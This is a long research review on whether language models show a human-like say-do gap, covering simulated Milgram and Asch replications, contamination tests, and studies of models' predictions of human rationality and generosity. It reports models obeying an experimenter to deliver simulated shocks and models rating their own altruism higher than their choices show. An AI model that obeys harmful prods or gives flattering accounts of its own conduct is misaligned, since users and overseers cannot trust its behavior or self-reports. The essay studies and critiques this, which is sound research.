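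The 79% is hard to interpret because, when a model refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. Ben-Zion stresses that they did not tell it what to decide. But asking a model to imagine being a participant in Milgram's own scenario is, in effect, asking it what Milgram's participants did, and psychology textbooks report the answer. The instruction also gave some models that had refused another chance to obey. Counting the first refusals separately would easily show how much of the 79% depends on the instruction.

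Afterwards the researchers asked the agents to judge the morality of their actions, and the agents consistently rated higher voltages as less moral than lower ones. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood they had done wrong and did it anyway. The ratings support only a weaker claim, because an agent can rate 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15, without judging any of them wrong. The researchers also did not ask the agents beforehand whether they would continue. To test the say-do gap fully, researchers would need to ask the model that question in a separate conversation before the experiment and compare its answer with its button presses.

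### Naming the experiment

A model in a simulated Milgram experiment might give the shocks for at least three reasons. It might have picked up the human tendency to yield to authority from human text in general. It might recall the experiment and reproduce the known result. Or it might be following instructions, since training rewards an assistant for doing what a prompt asks. The model would have inherited the human say-do gap only in the first case, but all three can produce the same behavior.

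Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tries to distinguish between such explanations. His benchmark, PsyAgentBench, runs classic experiments on open models in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment (for instance, "a replication of the Asch conformity experiment") or presents the same task as routine work. The content is either the textbook material or an invented equivalent unlikely to resemble anything in the training text. He released 41,904 trials, but these are not 41,904 independent observations because they come from repeated calls to the same few models.

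In psychologist Solomon Asch's famous 1950s experiment, a participant has to say which of three lines matches a reference line. The answer is obvious, but several other people, secretly working with the experimenter, first give the same wrong answer aloud. Participants go along with them about a third of the time. This too is a say-do gap of a sort, since participants can see the right answer but give another.

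Bose scripted five such companions and tested three models. Without the label, no model conformed in more than 1% of trials. With it, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of the textbook trials, while the two Llama models from Meta stayed at or near zero. In its replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group, so it hadn't misread the lines.

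Bose ran four more experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. Anchoring is the shift of an estimate toward an arbitrary number seen beforehand, and his index for it runs from 0 (the number has no effect) to 1 (the model returns the number as its answer). Framing is the effect of wording on a choice. People prefer a sure outcome to a gamble when the options are described as lives saved, but lean toward the gamble when the same options are described as lives lost. Sunk cost is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what it has already cost. The table compares gpt-oss-120B with approximate figures for people.

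| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of this counts against a shared disposition. A disposition should not need a label, and conformity and framing vanish without one. Anchoring appears without a label, but only on invented quantities, where the number in the prompt is the only information available and relying on it is reasonable. People let the number sway them even when they know something about the subject. The result on sunk cost also bears on Milgram, because psychologists have offered sunk cost as one explanation for why his participants kept going. In the run of Milgram's experiment closest to the original, gpt-oss-120B reached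 the last button only once in 30 attempts.

Recall explains why the label affects conformity, but it doesn't explain everything in the table. If the model were repeating the known result of a framing study, the effect should be strongest in the textbook scenario, but it was stronger in the invented one. Bose suggests that the model may have learned a more general pattern, that framing studies are supposed to show a difference, and may follow it more readily when it doesn't remember a specific answer. He tested only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario for framing, so the comparison is weak evidence. Recall also doesn't explain why naming the sunk-cost study has no effect, since the training text presumably includes accounts of the sunk-cost effect too.

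A prompt that names or describes a conformity study is a strong hint to conform, and a model trained to be helpful may follow it. But gpt-oss-120B does not follow every hint of this kind, since naming the anchoring study did not make it drift away from facts it knew. Bose mentions a test he has not yet run, giving a task the wrong label. If a model stops conforming when a line-matching task is labeled as an anchoring study, it was following the label, and if it still conforms, it has recognized the task.

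Single sentences about character also had large effects. Bose told some models that they were warm, cooperative and valued group harmony. With this sentence and the label, the larger Llama model conformed in 46.2% of the textbook trials but only 3.8% of the invented ones. This looks like recall of the particular experiment, although some of the difference arose because the invented task was harder for the Llama models. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of the textbook trials and 85.8% of the invented ones, which looks more like a general willingness to do what the sentence describes. A sentence about being skeptical and comfortable with disagreement eliminated conformity in all three models and reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B. Bose treats these results as effects of an instruction, not of a simulated personality, because the sentences nearly spell out the behavior.

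Bose's last experiment drew on the finding that people placed in a group on a trivial basis, such as a taste for one painter over another, tend to favor that group when they hand out rewards. When Bose named this study and gave gpt-oss-120B no character, the model declined to hand out the rewards in 23.8% of the textbook trials. Adding either sentence about character cut refusals to 2.5% or less. Bose cannot tell whether any identity would do this or only the two he tried. But if having an identity makes a model more willing to take part, Ben-Zion's instruction to "imagine that you are human" could raise obedience on its own.

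### Changing one word

Contamination is easier to detect in tests that have right answers. Bose cites work that rewrote the options of familiar multiple-choice questions so that models could no longer rely on remembered wording, and accuracy fell by an average of 57%. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to moral judgment. An earlier study had compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's and found a correlation of .95. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too close to the training text, so they substantially changed the meaning of 30 of them by altering only a few words or, in one case, a single letter.

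The average ratings of some of these items show the effect. Negative numbers mean that an act is immoral.

| Original act | Changed to | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbor gets in | an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
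| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to gain information | taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

When the items about the beard, the elevator and the debts were reworded, people's ratings changed but GPT-4's hardly moved. GPT-4 rated paying debts before feeding one's children slightly higher than the original. But it could follow a change of meaning, since its rating of the wounded fighter item moved further than people's did. Schröder and colleagues attribute such failures to how models generalize, because training teaches a model to respond similarly to similar strings of text, and "shame" and "shave" appear in nearly identical strings.

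Schröder and colleagues report notable discrepancies even for Centaur, a model built to simulate human behaviour. Its developers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments. They claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", which should include the 30 short sentences in this test. Schröder and colleagues also found that different models gave very different answers to the new items.

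This is evidence that a close match on published material can come from recall, which weakens every claim of resemblance based on such material. But it does not show that the models had memorized these scenarios. A model that takes "shave" for a misprint of "shame" would give the same ratings, and some human averages may be near zero because puzzled readers disagreed with one another. The items also test only what models say about other people's acts. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites, so newer models might do better on the mosquito item.

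### What would decide between the explanations

Milgram's own variations on his experiment offer the best test. If models share a human disposition, their obedience should rise and fall with the same features that affected people's. If they are recalling his results, their obedience rate should tend towards the famous 65% wherever the scenario looks familiar. If they are merely following instructions, their obedience should depend on how firmly the experimenter speaks but not on where the learner sits.

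| Change to the experiment | Shared disposition | Recall | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner is in the same room | Obeys less, as people did | Obeys about as often, unless it has read about this version | No change |
| The experimenter gives a direct order | Stops, as people did | Continues, since the known outcome is to continue | Continues more often |
| An invented study with the same structure | Obeys about as often as people in the same study | Obeys less, unless it recognizes the plot | Obeys if the prompt asks it to |

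The invented study is the hardest to run because it needs human participants. Without their results, nobody would know how a model that shared human dispositions should behave. Repeating Milgram's procedure in full would be unethical, but the study could use a milder harm. For example, a supervisor might ask a participant to dock a stranger's pay for mistakes, by a little more each time, while the stranger sends messages asking the participant to stop. The researchers would ask one group of people what they would do and put another group through it, then do the same with a model in separate conversations. They could then compare the say-do gap in people with the model's, with no published result for the model to recall.

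The test with the direct order needs less work because Pihlakas and Dagohoy have published their transcripts. In half of their conditions, the experimenter's last prod was Milgram's own, "You have no other choice, you must go on", followed by an instruction to press the next button. Anyone could count how many models pressed it.

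## Whether models expect people to be more rational and generous than they are

The people Milgram consulted before his obedience experiment expected much better conduct than he observed, and language models may have learned the same kind of expectation from what people write. If so, they would predict and simulate better conduct than people actually show.

This would shrink the say-do gap among simulated people. Suppose again that 95% of people say they would return a lost wallet and 75% do. A model that gets the first figure right but expects 87% of people to return the wallet will produce a gap of 8 points instead of 20. Such a model would have learned what people believe about how others behave, and a researcher who used it to study hypocrisy would find less than there is. Where people act better than they say they will, as LaPiere's hoteliers did, the same error would widen the gap.

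### Predicting choices between gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how models expect people to choose between monetary gambles. From a dataset of 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles, they used the 9,831 in which participants saw the probabilities and received feedback. At least 15 people answered each problem five times each, and the dataset includes the share of answers for each gamble.

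Liu and colleagues' standard of rational choice was expected value, the amount a gamble would pay on average over many plays. It is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = Σᵢ pᵢ × xᵢ

Suppose machine A pays $5 for certain, and machine B pays $10 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. The expected value of A is $5 and that of B is 0.6 × $10 = $6, so someone who maximizes expected value picks B. Many people would take the certain $5 instead. But people also tend to like long shots, and many would take a 1% chance of $200, which has an expected value of $2, over a certain $3.

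The models predicted which gamble one person would choose, predicted what percentage of a group would choose each gamble, and simulated a participant by choosing a gamble themselves. They either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how strongly their predictions for one person correlated with people's actual choices and with the choices of someone who maximizes expected value.

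| Model | People's choices, direct answer | People's choices, after reasoning | Expected value, direct answer | Expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.58 | not run | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated only 0.48 with expected value, so after reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would be far more rational than they are. The results were almost the same when it simulated a participant, with its choices correlating 0.93 with expected value and 0.61 with people's choices. Reasoning made the models' predictions of people slightly more accurate, but it also moved those predictions much closer to the choices with the highest expected value.

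The models didn't base their predictions on expected value alone, though. A program that always chose the option with the higher expected value would score 0.48 against people's choices. GPT-4o scored 0.61, so where it departed from expected value, it tended to do so in the same direction as people.

Asking about one person also exaggerates the error. If 55% of people choose machine A, the best answer to "which machine does the person choose?" is always A, even from a forecaster who knows that 45% choose B. Asking for percentages avoids this problem, and the models still overestimated how rational people are. After reasoning, GPT-4o's predicted percentages correlated 0.85 with expected value. The average squared difference between its predictions and the choices of a perfect maximizer was 0.07, compared with 0.26 for real people.

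A more serious problem is that every prompt described people as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that reasons from that sentence will naturally calculate expected values. Liu and colleagues tried describing the chooser as a man or woman of various ages, and GPT-4o's reasoned predictions still correlated at least 0.96 with expected value. When they made the chooser a monkey, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.87, and the correlation with real human choices rose to 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the men and women. The stated goal therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since changing the description of the chooser also changed the predictions.

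When the models answered without reasoning first, their answers were noisy rather than idealized. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers. In the theory that fitted best, GPT-4 Turbo used the probabilities as stated most of the time and ignored them the rest of the time.

### Reading other people's preferences

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues had models infer people's preferences from their choices. The task comes from a 2017 study by Jern and colleagues, whose participants saw 47 choices made by another person and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular candy. Someone who takes a single black candy over a bag of four other candies probably likes black candies a lot, but taking a bag with a black candy in it is no evidence of that if it was the only bag available.

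Psychologists usually model such inferences by assuming that people are roughly rational. If U is the total value that a person places on the contents of an option, then

P(choosing option j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

If someone values a black candy at 2 and every other candy at 1, the probability that they take one black candy over four others is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(4)), or about 12%. Anyone who sees them do so should suspect that black candies are worth more than 2 to them, and can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much. In Jern's experiment, people's rankings correlated 0.98 with the rankings from this kind of model, so people interpret one another's choices as if the choosers were close to rational.

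The models ranked the choices much as people did. Liu and colleagues asked them to compare the choices two at a time, and after reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with people's. When the options were electric shocks instead of candies, the correlation was 0.87, higher than GPT-4o's correlation with any of the rational models (0.74 at most). Liu and colleagues conclude that models, like people, expect others to behave more rationally than they do.

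The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. The candy task has something close to a right answer, so a model could match people's rankings by reasoning correctly, without having absorbed any belief about human nature. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked people to predict other people's choices between the gambles. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted that others would be closer to neutral about risk than they actually were. People and models err in the same direction, but nobody yet knows whether they err by the same amount.

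### What newer models do

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Later studies of risky choice have mostly measured what models choose for themselves rather than what they predict people will choose. In a gambling task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini and a DeepSeek model followed expected value almost deterministically, while people and the other models varied more. But all the models distorted probabilities more than people did, overrating likely events and underrating unlikely ones. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that most models resemble people in their attitude to risk and their weighting of probabilities. The main difference was that people were far less consistent when choosing between losses than between gains.

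A number-guessing game gives better evidence about what newer models expect of people, because the best move depends on what others will do. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to, say, two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, then 15, and so on down to 0, where nobody can gain by changing their number. A player who picks 22 is betting that the others will average about 33. People seldom carry this reasoning far. In experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10.

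Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models from 2024 play against the kinds of opponents people had faced in earlier experiments. All but Llama 3.1 8B generally chose lower numbers than people had. The models adjusted their numbers to their opponents, so they weren't just repeating the textbook answer, and the paper concludes that they treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players treat theirs. Their reasoning was still imperfect. With only two players, 0 can never lose, because the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, but no model chose it consistently.

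The published version of the study includes newer models, among them Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. HSE University's press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that models often lose by playing "too smart", whether their opponents are first-year students or experienced scientists. So the tendency to overestimate people's rationality in this game has persisted through at least one generation of models.

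Other games and set-ups give the opposite result. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Siting Estee Lu found that models playing the same kind of game reasoned between zero and one step ahead, less than people in experiments. Alekseenko and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which models were less sophisticated than people in a game about requesting money.

### How much people will give

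Generosity is more relevant to the say-do gap than gambling is, because people want to seem generous. Economists measure it with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to share with another, who has no say. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 such experiments in 12 countries. For each experiment, they asked it how 1,000 people living in that country would choose.

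For one American version, with ten $1 bills in an envelope, GPT-4 predicted that out of 1,000 people, about 200 would keep everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would leave half, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave it all. Average giving would then be about 37.5%, assuming, as Capraro and colleagues did, that the people who leave less than half or more than half are spread evenly over the possible amounts.

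Across the 94 experiments with the standard rules, people gave an average of 30.6% of the money. GPT-4 predicted 42.4% and overestimated giving in 74 of the 94. In 41 of these experiments, the researchers could also compare the distribution of people's choices.

| Choice | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

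GPT-4 correctly predicted that giving clusters at these three points, but it got the proportions wrong. It underestimated the shares of selfish and fair-minded people, and predicted two and a half times as many people giving everything away as actually did. People tend to write about those who give everything away, so the error is consistent with reporting bias in the training text.

GPT-4 overestimated altruism in other versions of the game too. In one set of experiments, players had two options, and researchers changed only the verb describing the options. When the verb was "boost", 5% of people acted altruistically, while GPT-4 predicted 36.8%. When it was "steal", 29% declined to steal, while GPT-4 predicted 55%. GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would bring out the most altruism. When players could also take money from the other person, it correctly predicted that fewer would give,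 but it also predicted that players would give on balance, whereas real players took on balance.

*A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), the published version of the study, reports the same optimism in GPT-4o. The study tested older models, so it doesn't show whether current ones are as optimistic.

Capraro and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 did better on experiments that had been online before its training data ended in 2021. It didn't, so it wasn't recalling the results. In Bose's conformity experiment, by contrast, a model conformed when the prompt named the study. GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of dictator games, but it still predicted more generosity than the experiments found.

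An error of this size can hide a say-do gap. Suppose people in a survey said they would give 40% of the money on average (an invented figure). The real gap would be 9.4 points. A model that reproduced the survey correctly but predicted 42.4% for the game would show people giving slightly more than they said they would.

The evidence on cheating is less direct. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to simulate groups of people. In a class with hard assignments and strict rules about lateness, students cheated only after the researchers gave them a private room to talk in. They may just have needed somewhere to arrange it. In another simulation, shoppers left their carts in the parking lot only when they received information hinting at what was at stake for them. Real shoppers do this without a hint, so this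 result looks more like a default toward idealized behavior, although it is only one scenario.

Sreedhar and colleagues also simulated games in which players contribute to a shared pot. The simulations reproduced the direction in which various changes to the game affect people, but often exaggerated the effects. The paper cites work in which a model's simulated results for 70 social science experiments correlated 0.85 with the published results and 0.90 with unpublished ones that it could not have read. Models can be good at predicting which of two situations will make people behave better and still be wrong about how well people behave in either. Such errors matter for the say-do gap, which is the difference between how people say they will behave and how they do behave.

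### How generously models play

Many more studies have had models play these games than have asked them to predict how people play, but a model's own generosity is weak evidence of what it expects from others.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games. He found that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people, but he could seldom extract the size of the difference. The only verifiable comparison in cooperation games comes from a 2023 study of the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In that study, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

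Teo explains the pattern with two equations:

human choice = game-theoretic choice + δ

model's choice = game-theoretic choice

Here δ is the human departure from theory, which he attributes to people's limited capacity for calculation. He argues that models lack it because they retrieve the solutions to famous games from their training text. This explanation fits the number-guessing game but not the prisoner's dilemma, where the game-theoretic choice is always to betray and GPT-3.5 was further from theory than people were. In the dictator game, a purely self-interested player gives nothing, so models that give more than people do are also further from theory.

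Being more rational and being more generous are therefore different departures from human behavior, and in these games they go in opposite directions. But a textbook or an advice column would recommend both working out the odds before betting and sharing with others. If models learn what people are like from prescriptive text of this kind, they would make both errors. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results better than Teo's equations do.

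Not all results fit this pattern. Teo's own table includes a 2024 comparison with 88,595 people, in which GPT models were on average "statistically indistinguishable from a random human". *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten leading models. Four were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and for the other four the comparison depended on the amount of money. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) gave models human identities in dictator games and found that their giving varied widely with the model and the wording, in no clear pattern. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before they answer gave more when researchers induced sadness in them, as people do.

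Results on cooperation are also mixed. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models did well in repeated games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and badly in games where players have to coordinate. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim against idealization in its title. If a model can predict how often people cooperate in a range of games, it can't always overestimate their generosity.

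The size of the say-do gap in simulated people also depends on what models make them say. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, had five models play people of various ages, incomes and personalities, who rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to do things like help, donate and volunteer. Fifty-four real people did the same. GPT-3.5's simulated people were more willing than the real people, GPT-4o's and Qwen 2.5's were about as willing, and DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's were less willing. The models therefore showed no general tendency to exaggerate how willing people say they are. If GPT-4o reproduces people's stated willingness about correctly but overestimates how much they give, the gap in its simulated people will be too small. But the willingness and giving results concern different acts,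 so one can't simply be subtracted from the other.

### Whether the picture comes from text or from post-training

Both groups that asked models for predictions suggest the same two causes. Liu and colleagues note that writers and editors remove mistakes from books and articles, which may give a model the impression that people reason better than they do. They also suggest that human raters reward answers that match their own expectations of people, which are too high. Capraro and colleagues likewise suspect either the training text or the training on raters' preferences, which may have encouraged an agreeable view of human nature.

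The gambling experiments complicate both explanations. The same GPT-4o model produced predictions that correlated 0.28 with expected value when it answered directly and 0.94 when it reasoned first. A fixed belief that people are rational should have appeared in both cases. Instead, when the model reasons, it may treat a question full of probabilities and dollar amounts as a homework problem, then assume the person in the question would reach the same answer. It could have learned to do this from textbooks or from training on math problems.

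Kumar and colleagues showed with Qwen that text can change a model's picture of people, but the effect of a concentrated dose of documents is weak evidence about the ordinary mixture of training text. Base models reportedly predict people's play in repeated games better than aligned models do, which would point to post-training as the source of the optimism. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that models also overrate themselves, claiming 77.5% altruism on average and showing 65.6%, so an aligned model's optimism may not be specific to people.

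Giving Capraro and colleagues' instructions to a base model and to its aligned version would test where the optimism comes from. If the base model also predicts that people will give about 42%, the optimism comes from the text. If it predicts about 30% and the aligned model 42%, post-training is responsible. The base model would need the task phrased as a passage to complete, such as a paper's results section that breaks off before the percentages. Because a results section is descriptive text, it might produce an accurate figure from either model, so both models should get both the paper and the question. If the aligned model is accurate when it completes the paper but optimistic when it answers the question, it has accurate information about people, and the question elicits something other than that information.

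The idea about raters is easier to check. To train on human preferences, developers usually build a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score an answer. Researchers could write pairs of forecasts for the same dictator game, one that gives the true figures and one that overstates how many people share, and see which the reward model scores higher. A result that Shapira and colleagues derived for flattery implies that post-training would push a model toward the kinder forecasts if they already earn more reward on average. If the reward model preferred the accurate forecasts, raters' optimism would be an unlikely cause.

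## Whether models predict themselves and other people differently

People somewhat overestimate how well others will behave, and they overestimate their own behavior much more. If language models had picked up this habit from human writing, they would describe their own conduct more favorably and less accurately than anyone else's. This is harder to test in models than in people, because a model may really behave differently from the people whose conduct it predicts.

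### The daffodil study

Most people think they are kinder than their peers, so some must be too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves. *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) investigated which of these errors explains the belief.

One of their studies used a charity drive at Cornell University, in which students sell daffodils for the American Cancer Society. A month before the drive, the researchers asked about 250 students in a classroom whether they would buy a daffodil and how many of the others would. A couple of days after the drive, they asked who had bought one (Dye, 2010, *Science Behind 'Holier-Than-Thou'*). Of the students, 83% had said they would buy a daffodil, and they had expected 56% of their peers to do so. Afterward, 43% said they had bought one (Dunning, 2013, *The paradox of knowing*), though the true figure may have been lower. The students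 overestimated themselves by 40 points and one another by 13.

The same thing happened when students played a prisoner's dilemma. They expected 64% of the other players to cooperate, and 61% of players did, but 84% had said they would cooperate themselves. *On the psychology of self-prediction* lists other areas where people overrate their future selves, including donating blood, saving money and voting.

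Epley and Dunning's explanation is that people use base rates, the shares of a population that act in a given way, to predict others but are unwilling to use them to predict themselves. Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism". People know that crowds and temptation affect everyone else's behavior, but they think their own behavior depends on their intentions.

In a later experiment, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of students who were either alone or in a group of three. The students helped 50% of the time when alone and 23% of the time in a group. Other students had put their own chance of helping at about 90% in both cases, and had predicted that the rate among other people would fall from 72% alone to 50% in a group. Their predictions about others were more than 20 points too high but got the effect of the group about right, while their predictions about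 themselves did not account for it.

In one of the voting studies, people's predictions of their own voting were only slightly more accurate than their peers' predictions. People's own predictions correlated .51 with what they did, and the predictions of peers who had received five facts about them correlated .48. Even people who overrate their chance of voting could have had a larger advantage on this measure if they knew something useful about themselves that their peers didn't.

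The finding has limits. Children at a summer school on Mallorca said how many candies they would give away. Those from countries such as Britain later gave many fewer than they had said, while those from countries such as Spain gave about as many. Both groups predicted their peers accurately. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes experiments in which people felt more superior to others about avoiding bad acts than about doing good ones.

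When people predict their own cheating, the error can even reverse. *Published in JESP* (Urban, 2024) summarizes two experiments by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad, with more than 3,000 participants in Canada and the United States. On a mathematics task, people cheated much less than other participants predicted they themselves would. On a different task, the error disappeared. In both experiments, people expected others to cheat much more than they would themselves, so on the mathematics task their predictions about others were even less accurate. Across these studies, people predict better behavior from themselves than from others, but whether their self-predictions are also less accurate depends on the act.

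### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) put a similar contrast to six models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and the offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The offenses come in four degrees of severity. The mildest fraud pads a travel expense by $20, and the worst pads a department's travel budget by $20,000. The researchers wrote 27 versions of each combination of severity and closeness, and asked three questions about every version:

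- Is it right to report it in that situation?
- Do people report it in that situation?
- Do you report it in that situation?

That makes 1,296 prompts, each of which asked for a yes or no and a reason.

On average, the models said in more than 90% of cases that reporting the crime was right, and in more than 90% that they would report it. They predicted that people would report it in only about half. For all three questions, they said yes more often when the crime was worse and less often when the offender was closer to the witness, but closeness lowered their predictions about people far more than their other two answers.

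The models' reasons differed too. In one scenario, a man's best friend breaks into a house and steals the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, because friendship shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. It also answered that people don't report, because they are loyal and afraid of betraying a friend. The models used words about loyalty more often when predicting people than when answering about themselves.

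An earlier workshop version, *Mind the Gap: LLM Actions vs. Human Social Understanding in Moral Dilemmas* (2025), asked whether the model would report, whether the user would, whether people in that position would, and whether the model would advise them to. The models predicted reporting more often for themselves than for people. The workshop paper suggests that models follow a kind of duty to uphold fairness and safety when answering for themselves, and take account of social bonds when reasoning about people.

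These results count against the simplest form of the inheritance view, in which a model does whatever its training text shows people doing. Such a model would give the same answer about itself as about people, and would report about half the time. The results are compatible with the view that models draw on two kinds of text, because that view also predicts the ideal answer to a bare question. The question "Do you report it?" measures only what a model says it would do, and the study contains no scene in which the model has to act.

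The models may also have inherited people's habit of predicting their own behavior too favorably. People who write about themselves tend to say that they would do the right thing and that others often wouldn't. A model that learned to continue such writing would predict that it reports in 90% of cases and that other people do in 50%, just as the students expected 83% of themselves and 56% of their peers. The say-do gap would then come from copying what people say about themselves, whatever the model does.

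The wording of the prompts allows a less interesting explanation. They describe someone who witnesses a crime committed by "their best friend", then ask, "Do you report it?" If "you" means the model, the offender is somebody else's friend, and the model has no loyalty to set aside. A person with no connection to the burglar would probably report him more readily too. Writing "you witness" and "your best friend" would remove the ambiguity, although the model would then have to play a character who has friends.

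The models' predictions about people also lack a proper check. Four annotators from the research team judged 80 of the scenarios, and their judgments correlated strongly with the models' predictions. But they judged whether each case *should* be reported, not whether people would report it, and all four agreed in only 61% of cases. Nobody measured how often people report such offenses, so the figure of about half could be much too high or too low.

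Models also differ in how they answer the question about themselves. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to "Do you report it?" only 82% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the other two questions. The researchers attributed unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but those should have affected all three questions about equally. The model may sometimes have objected to answering as if it were a witness.

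The researchers also tested four versions of the open model OLMo. One predicted that people would report 75% of the time and that it would do so itself only 60% of the time, the reverse of the human pattern. In two others, the model's own decision fell between its ideal and its prediction of people. One of these rated reporting as right in 84% of cases, but predicted that people would report in 11% and that it would do so in 53%. So a model's answer about what it would do doesn't always match its ideal, even when it is asked directly.

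### Rating oneself and choosing

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Sandro Andric compared how altruistic 24 models claimed to be with the choices they made. The models rated 15 statements about users who are considering a small favor, such as "I usually encourage them to do it", from 1 to 7. He converted each average rating into a percentage, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%. The models then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 scenarios, and he counted how often they picked the generous one. On average, the models claimed 77.5% altruism and showed 65.6%.

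Andric calls a model overconfident if its rating is more than 5 points above its choices. By that standard, 18 of the 24 models were overconfident, five were well calibrated, and one, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. xAI's Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, scoring 89% on the ratings and 56% on the choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% on the ratings and 85% on the choices.

The size of the effect, d, was 1.08. Here d is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how much they vary from one model to another:

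d = 11.9 / 11.0 ≈ 1.08

Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large. Here d compares the average gap with how much the gap varies among models, so it doesn't measure how much the gap matters in practice. If every gap were a tenth as big, the average would be about 1 point and d would still be 1.08.

The 11.9-point gap may not mean anything, because the two percentages probably measure different things. The gap is less than one step on the rating scale, where a 5 on every statement converts to 67% and a 6 converts to 83%. A model can accurately rate its generosity at 5.65 without choosing the generous option 77.5% of the time. The result would be easier to interpret if Andric had asked each model how often it would choose that option in these 17 scenarios. He recommends that future evaluations ask models to predict their own behavior.

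The choices are also extreme. In one scenario, a friend with $100 can keep all of it or donate all of it. In another, someone who sees a stranger drowning can wait for help or swim out, and waiting counts as the selfish option, although it may well be wiser. In a pilot study that included a balanced third option, every model chose it every time. Andric understandably removed it to make the models commit to one side, so the 65.6% figure describes how models choose when their preferred answer is unavailable.

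Andric acknowledges another mismatch. To keep models from hedging, he framed the scenarios as advice to a friend, so they show what a model recommends rather than what it would give up. This matters less than he suggests, because many of the statements in the self-rating are also about advice to users. The small number of scenarios is a bigger problem. Each accounts for about 6 points, so a different answer in one could move a model from well calibrated to overconfident.

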